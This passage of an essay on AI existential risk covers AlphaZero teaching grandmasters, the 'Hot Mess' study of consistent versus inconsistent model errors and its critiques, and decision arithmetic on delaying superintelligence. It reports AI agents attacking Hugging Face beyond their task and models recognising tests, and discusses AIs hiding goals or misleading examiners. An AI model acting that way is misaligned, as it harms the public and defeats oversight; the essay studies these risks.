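| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

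In one position, AlphaZero's plan was to attack with a bishop, provoke its opponent into advancing a pawn, and retreat the bishop on the next move. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to the retreat square, which looked natural and saved time. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, he understood that the opponent's advanced pawn would become a weakness, which even made a later queen sacrifice work.

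Each player in the experiment saw only 12 to 16 positions at each stage, so the fourth grandmaster's improvement came from one extra correct answer. The experiment had no comparison group, and the later positions may have been easier. The players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, so they may have learned more than their scores show.

Still, the results fit Hanson's view much better than Vinge's comparison with goldfish. Once someone had found good examples, people could follow ideas they could never have invented. But the researchers had selected ideas that were teachable, and even after the lesson the grandmasters missed about half of AlphaZero's moves. They were also some of the world's best chess players, studying a program that had no reason to hide its ideas, in a game whose goal everyone knew. An AI that was trying to mislead its examiners would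 be much harder to learn from.

### Consistent and inconsistent failure

Someone who can't predict exactly how an AI will fail might still predict the kind of failure. The AI might steadily pursue the wrong goal, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, or it might make a mess of whatever it is doing. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues tried to measure which kind is more common, and how this changes as tasks get harder and models improve.

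They used a standard way of dividing errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in a system's average behaviour, and variance measures how much its behaviour changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose three ovens are set to 200 degrees. The first always heats to 210, so its squared error is 100, and all of it is bias. The second heats to 190 half the time and 210 the other half. Its squared error is also 100, but its average is exactly right, so all of the error is variance. The third alternates between 200 and 220, so its average is 210 and its squared error is 200, half of it bias and half variance.

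Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for an oven set to 200 that always reaches 210, and 1 for an oven set to 200 that switches between 190 and 210. Because error-incoherence is a share of the error and not the total, it can rise even as a system's total error falls.

The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were frontier models in the summer of 2025. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing real software bugs, and answering questions such as whether the model would mind being switched off.

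The clearest result was that errors became less consistent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. This was true of every model and every kind of task tested. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

Making models larger had mixed effects. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest ones, though this latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a mathematical surface step by step. As these networks got larger, their bias (systematic error) fell faster than their variance (inconsistent error).

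#### Why this might point to accidents

To take over the world, an AI would presumably have to take many actions toward the same goal over a long time, perhaps through many copies of itself. If its failures lead to a different outcome each time, one copy's error is more likely to hinder another's than to help it. Hägele and colleagues therefore think their results are some evidence that future failures will look more like industrial accidents. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

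Such an accident could still kill many people. But the AI that caused it wouldn't resist the people repairing the damage, and they could learn from what happened. This matters for existential risk because the case for near-certain doom relies on an AI that keeps going until nobody can stop it.

Hägele and colleagues make an exception for goals that developers train into a system by mistake. They divide bias into the gap between what the system does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. As AI improves, it may close the first gap while the second remains. Wiener's bottle factory failed because of the second gap, since the machine did exactly what its owner asked. They conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about badly chosen training goals.

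#### Objections to the hot mess paper

In *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a critique on LessWrong, RobertM argues that the researchers reported their results selectively. He reads most of the experiments as showing that larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models'. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that this depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that he thought the relationship between model size and consistency was complex. The team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured and that they had overstated some implications for superintelligence, and they revised their blog post.

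RobertM's more important objection is that incoherence measures the share of error that is inconsistent, not the amount of error. Suppose a system makes 10 units of consistent error and 10 of inconsistent error on easy tasks, and 20 and 80 units on hard ones. Its incoherence has risen from 50 to 80 per cent, but its consistent error has also doubled. For anyone worried that a system will steadily pursue a wrong goal, the relevant figure is the 20 units, not the 80 per cent. Sohl-Dickstein answered that it is still much better for a system's errors to be mostly variance, because its wrong goals would then differ between copies and over time. That seems right for a fixed total error, but the total won't stay fixed.

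Others questioned the link with long reasoning. One commenter thought harder tasks would obviously produce more random mistakes, but saw no reason to expect more deliberate misbehaviour. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question was meant to control for difficulty, but *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that long arguments may be able to support more of a question's wrong answers than short ones can. If so, the pattern would come from the questions, and we could learn little about the models from it.

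Good strategy can also look like confusion on this measure. A strong poker player bluffs unpredictably, so a judge who looked only at her bets would call her inconsistent, even though she reliably wins. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring winnings instead of bets. But they then need to know which result the player wants, and people don't know this about an AI with a hidden goal.

Sohl-Dickstein says that a scheming AI would show up as bias, because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted. But such an AI could have passed these tests, which had known right answers, and any mistakes it made might not have been deliberate.

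The paper also makes a counting argument that systems that steadily pursue a fixed goal are a vanishingly small share of all possible systems. RobertM replied, with help from an AI model, that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, yet developers have built them. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said this was his point, since every useful property takes hard work. But AI companies are working hard to build systems that can carry out long projects, so the counting argument is no reason to expect them to fail.

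One defender of the paper made a more modest claim, that inconsistent failures are extremely weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky expects AI systems to become very good at achieving things before they learn what people want. If he is right, a capable system should fail consistently, because it would know how to get what it was after. The defender's assessment seems about right. The results make it less plausible that today's models are steadily pursuing hidden goals, and they support Grace's suggestion that an AI might have goals without pursuing them relentlessly.

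#### From current models to superintelligence

Sohl-Dickstein trusts measured trends more than thought experiments, because trends in loss have often held from toy systems to powerful ones. This is a fair challenge to people who argue about superintelligence entirely from first principles. But his own team found no consistent relationship between a model's size and the kind of errors it made, so their results give no clear trend to extrapolate. The models they tested were also much less capable than those available a year later.

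Even a real trend towards inconsistent errors might not make a superintelligence safe. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports Sohl-Dickstein's earlier suggestion that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By that formula, an AI that became ten times as capable and half as coherent would still be five times as effective.

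Reliability matters in a similar way. An AI that has a 1 per cent chance of making a ruinous mistake at each step will almost never complete a plan of 1,000 steps. If the chance falls to 1 in 100,000, it will succeed about 99 per cent of the time. Its remaining mistakes could all be random, in which case people who studied them would learn very little about the goal it was pursuing the rest of the time.

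## How to act on a risk nobody can estimate well

Nobody can use tests of today's models to reliably estimate the probability that a future one will kill everyone, but governments and companies still have to decide whether to keep building more capable systems. They may not need an exact figure. To choose between two options, they only need to know whether the probability is above or below a threshold, which depends on how much would be lost under each option.

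### Proceeding or delaying

Suppose a government has to decide whether to let companies build a superintelligence now or make them wait ten years. Its advisers put the probability that going ahead would kill everyone at anything from 0.1 per cent to 33 per cent, which was Alexander's figure. They agree on three other numbers, which are purely illustrative:

- A catastrophe would kill 8 billion people.
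- Ten more years of safety research would cut the probability by a tenth, for example from 10 per cent to 9.
- A safe superintelligence would prevent one death in ten. About 60 million people die each year, so a ten-year delay would cost 60 million lives.

If the probability is p, the delay saves an average of 0.1 × p × 8 billion lives. It is worth its cost if p is higher than the break-even probability:

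cost of delay / (share of risk removed × loss) = 60 million / (0.1 × 8 billion) = 7.5 per cent.

If the risk is 0.1 per cent, the delay would save 800,000 lives on average but lead to 60 million deaths, so the government should proceed. If the risk is 33 per cent, the delay would save 264 million lives on average, more than the 60 million lost, so the government should wait. The advisers' range is consistent with either choice.

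The government could average over the range, but the principle of indifference again gives conflicting answers. If every percentage point is equally likely, the average is about 16.6 per cent and the government should wait. If every tenfold step is equally likely, so that the risk is as likely to lie between 0.1 and 1 per cent as between 1 and 10 per cent, the average is about 5.7 per cent and the government should proceed.

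Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, warns that "means are misleading" when estimates span several powers of ten, and prefers to stress that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent. That is a fair way to describe someone's beliefs. In the tenfold-step version of the example, half the probability lies below 1.8 per cent, although the average is 5.7 per cent. But the expected number of deaths depends on the average, and it can make sense to act on a risk that is unlikely, as people do when they insure their houses against fire.

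The other numbers matter as much as the probability. If ten years of research would halve the risk, the break-even point falls to 1.5 per cent. If it would remove only a hundredth of the risk, the break-even point rises to 75 per cent, and even the most pessimistic adviser should vote to proceed. If a delay would let a less careful country build the system first, it might increase the risk, and then no probability would justify the delay.

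Suppose a month of testing could remove a tenth of the risk but would result in 500,000 deaths. The break-even point would be about 0.06 per cent, which is below every adviser's estimate, so all of them should support the testing. People who disagree widely about the probability can therefore still agree on precautions with a low break-even point. Their disagreement matters only for choices whose break-even point falls within the range of their estimates.

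### When uncertainty adds to the danger

If a risk is equally likely to be 0 or 10 per cent, the expected loss is the same as if it were definitely 5 per cent, so uncertainty about the probability doesn't increase the expected loss here. But uncertainty about the size of a hazard can increase it if losses grow faster than the hazard does.

Suppose the damage from a flood rises with the square of its depth, so a flood of 2 metres does 4 units of damage. If the flood is equally likely to be 1 metre or 3 metres deep, the damage is either 1 or 9 units, which averages 5. The expected depth is still 2 metres, but the expected damage is a quarter higher.

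Uncertainty can lower the estimated risk as well as raise it. A bridge that holds 10 tonnes will support an 8-tonne lorry, but if the lorry is equally likely to weigh 4 or 12 tonnes, the chance of collapse rises to a half. A 12-tonne lorry would certainly break the bridge, but if the lorry is equally likely to weigh 8 or 16 tonnes, the chance of collapse falls to a half. Similarly, doubt about how powerful an AI would be should raise the estimated risk for someone who thought humanity could cope with it, and lower it for someone who was sure that humanity couldn't.

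The economist Martin Weitzman made the best-known argument that uncertainty should increase alarm, using climate change as his main example. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he started from the fact that scientists have to estimate how the climate works from limited evidence. They may be wrong about both the average warming to expect and how far the true figure could stray from it. Someone who allows for both errors should give extreme warming a higher probability than a bell curve would, which economists call a fat tail. More data help, but Weitzman argued that the tail stays fat even after people learn from them.

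A fat tail dominates the calculation only if the damage rises faster than the probability falls. Suppose each extra degree of warming is half as likely as the one before. If each degree does one and a half times as much damage as the last, it adds three-quarters as much to the expected loss, and the total is finite. If each does three times as much damage, it adds more than the last, and the total has no limit. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis then fails, because any finite cost looks worth paying. Weitzman called his version of this result the Dismal Theorem. Another economist, William Nordhaus, pointed out that the theorem holds only under certain circumstances, including both fat tails and a strong aversion to risk.

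The theorem is hard to apply to AI because it assumes unlimited losses. If the worst that can happen is the death of 8 billion people, the expected loss can't be more than 8 billion deaths times the probability, so we still need to know the probability. But Weitzman also made a simpler claim that does apply to AI. In *Some Basic Economics of Extreme Climate Change* (2009), he wrote that the probability of a disastrous collapse is not negligible, even though nobody can know it objectively. Being unable to calculate a risk doesn't justify treating it as zero, which is also what Alexander told Cowen.

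Another reason to be careful is that some mistakes cannot be undone. Suppose a new product has a 95 per cent chance of bringing a gain of 10 and a 5 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100. Selling it straight away is worth 4.5 on average. If the company could withdraw a bad product after losing only 1, selling straight away would be worth 9.45, and the company should try it and see. If the full loss is unavoidable once sales begin, the company would do better to spend 2 on a year of tests that show whether the product is bad, which raises the average to 7.5. The wait is worthwhile only because the company learns something from the tests.

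### Any imaginable disaster

Some people treat the loss from extinction as almost unlimited, because it would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. If that made the loss in the first example a million times greater, the break-even probability would fall from 7.5 per cent to about 1 in 13 million. A government that accepted this reasoning would have to delay AI because of a risk that almost everyone considers negligible.

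Critics think this shows that something has gone wrong with the reasoning. Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, an article about Weitzman's theorem, asks how much people should pay to avoid a tiny risk of total destruction. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, the economics blogger Smith (2025) notes that anyone can argue that all sorts of technologies might have unforeseen catastrophic consequences. This reminds Smith of the novelist Gregory Benford's advice, "Never do anything for the first time." Smith's examples are that synthetic biology might kill us all, that video games might entrance people so much that they stop having children, and that universal literacy and low child mortality may already have set humanity on a path to dwindling away.

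The same reasoning can be used to argue against delay. There is presumably some tiny chance that a plague will wipe out humanity during the ten years and that a superintelligence would have stopped it. If the stakes are astronomical whichever choice the government makes, the decision depends on which tiny probability is larger, and nobody can estimate either.

But some items on Smith's list are more plausible than others. Governments spend a great deal on preventing nuclear war because they know how it could happen. To justify similar spending on AI, someone has to show that a catastrophe is more than conceivable. The instrumental convergence argument and the experiments on emergent misalignment are attempts to do this. They make AI a better candidate than video games, though people disagree about how much better.

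### Who has to prove what

If nobody can prove that AI is safe or that it is dangerous, the result may depend on who has the burden of proof. The precautionary principle addresses this problem and has several versions. Governments agreed to a mild one in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off cost-effective measures to protect the environment from serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version forbids an activity until its proponents have shown that it is safe. Yampolskiy, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply the stronger version to superintelligence.

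Weitzman put the burden of proof on economists who leave deep uncertainty out of their calculations. According to BSI Economics' *Why should economists pay attention to extreme climate change scenarios?*, he thought his theorem justified a general precautionary principle. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead put the burden on people who want to restrict AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. By their argument, someone who wants to stop companies releasing AI models for public download, for example, has to justify the restriction to the people who would lose by it.

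This is a good principle, but it doesn't clearly favour the builders. A company that creates a superintelligence imposes a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it. Those people can just as reasonably reject the company's belief that the risk is small.

One problem with the strong precautionary principle is that nobody can prove that delay is safe either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also fears that if democratic countries don't build advanced AI, authoritarian governments will. Smith asks readers to imagine ancestors so afraid of agriculture that they remained hunter-gatherers forever. They could hardly have listed what they were giving up. If Cowen is right that nobody can foresee what a radical technology will bring, we also can't know what we would lose by going without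 it.

Smith's example is a stronger argument against a permanent ban, such as the one Yampolskiy wants, than against a delay. People who start farming a thousand years late lose only the benefits they would have had in the meantime. Those losses can be enormous, as the case of Amodei's father suggests on a small scale. But extinction would end the benefits of AI along with everything else.

### Rejecting the numbers

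Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of existential risk from AI, so they would object to the first example in this section regardless of its arithmetic. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for this risk.

A forecaster can rely on past cases, as car insurers do. Insurers have to decide which drivers to compare a customer with, but that choice might change their estimates by only about 20 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual comparisons for AI, such as the extinction of animals or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

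A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a reliable theory, and Narayanan and Kapoor, like Deutsch, allow this for asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from them how often a large one should occur. Physicists can use nuclear test data to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory exists for AI risk, which depends on future inventions and on how governments respond.

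That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, and a quarter gave 12 per cent or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent, and a quarter gave figures too close to zero to see on the graph.

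Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show whom to trust, because it can hide a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1 per cent. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring method and about a trillion with another.

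This argument is strong when the choice is between 1 per cent and one in a million, but weaker for the larger figures in the debate. By the formula in Narayanan and Kapoor's footnote, the first method needs roughly 1/ε⁴ forecasts, where ε is the lowest probability the second forecaster will give. If she never went below 33 per cent, about a hundred forecasts might be enough to reveal the flaw in her forecasting. But those forecasts would have to be about other subjects, so Narayanan and Kapoor could still doubt that they show anything about her judgement of AI.

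A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that people who give probabilities can be held to account, because others can track who is right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones such as test scores and economic effects. But nobody would be alive to check a correct forecast of extinction.

Their policy recommendation is harder to defend. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate. He agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also do some good if it is high. The reader is right, because anyone who accepts the example's other numbers but rejects the ten-year delay is acting, whether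 or not they say so, as though the probability is below 7.5 per cent.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should make society more resilient, so that it can absorb kinds of accidents and misuse that nobody has foreseen. This includes better defences against cyberattacks and closer monitoring of how AI systems fail. They think that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands would make society more fragile, because safety would depend on those few never failing.

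Resilience is attractive because it requires little prediction. A hospital with paper records and a generator can survive an attack on its computers whoever is behind it. Resilience also suits the inconsistent failures that Hägele and colleagues found in recent models. It is a much weaker defence against a superintelligence that works to prevent recovery. Because nobody recovers from extinction, resilience can help with existential risk only by stopping smaller disasters from growing.

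### Acting before the evidence is complete

Narayanan and Kapoor both contributed to the main official assessment of the subject, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report, which describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its dangers takes time to collect. If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for proof, they may leave people exposed.

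The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Some experts it cites think this could end in human extinction, while others find it implausible, and the report gives no probability. It concludes that governments have to prepare for a risk whose likelihood, nature and timing are "unusually ambiguous", and that managing it could require a lot of work in advance. It doesn't recommend any particular policy or say how much preparation would be justified.

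Bengio and colleagues also judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. They used evidence published before December 2025, so this judgement came well before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Some companies try to deal with the dilemma by making "if-then" commitments, deciding beforehand what they will do if a model turns out to have a dangerous ability. This lets them put off expensive measures without predicting when they will need them. But it works only if tests reveal the ability in time. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them, and that the thresholds are hard to set.

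*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) argues that the issue is whether the uncertainty about a catastrophic loss of control is large enough to deserve sustained study, not whether such a loss is likely. This is a lower standard, and the uncertainty surely meets it, since research requires few resources compared with what is at stake. But someone could accept this and still oppose every restriction on AI.

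### The 2026 calls to slow down

Amodei asked for much more than study when he called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when others proposed one, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about how more dangerous ones might go wrong. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Now he calls the models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. Unpredictability was already a reason to pause in 2023, so it does not seem to be his main one. Like the company in the product example, he considers a delay worthwhile only if people learn something from it.

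He gives two reasons for acting now. One is that AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and this could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. The other is the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

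Unpredictability plays some part in both reasons. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes the second as a concern about AI systems "acting in unexpected ways". But Amodei's argument relies mostly on his predictions that AI will keep improving quickly and that faults researchers have already seen will do more harm in more capable systems. Someone who thought AI's future was completely unpredictable couldn't make that argument or put a date on it.

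He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments to seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the idea and promised to admit evaluators too. Alberto points out in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some people suspected a marketing ploy before Anthropic's planned sale of shares, while others thought the proposal far too weak. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* saw an attempt to hold China back. Both objections are about who would gain from a delay and don't depend on how likely a catastrophe is.

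In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes laws that would require companies to assess risks, submit to audits and observe speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He also argues that the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, so he objects to thinking of it as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

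If he is right, the government in the first example should begin by asking how much each precaution would reduce the probability of catastrophe, rather than what that probability is. This is often easier to answer, since engineers can sometimes tell that one design is safer than another without knowing how safe either is. But the government would still have to predict how carefully every other developer will behave, including those it can't regulate.
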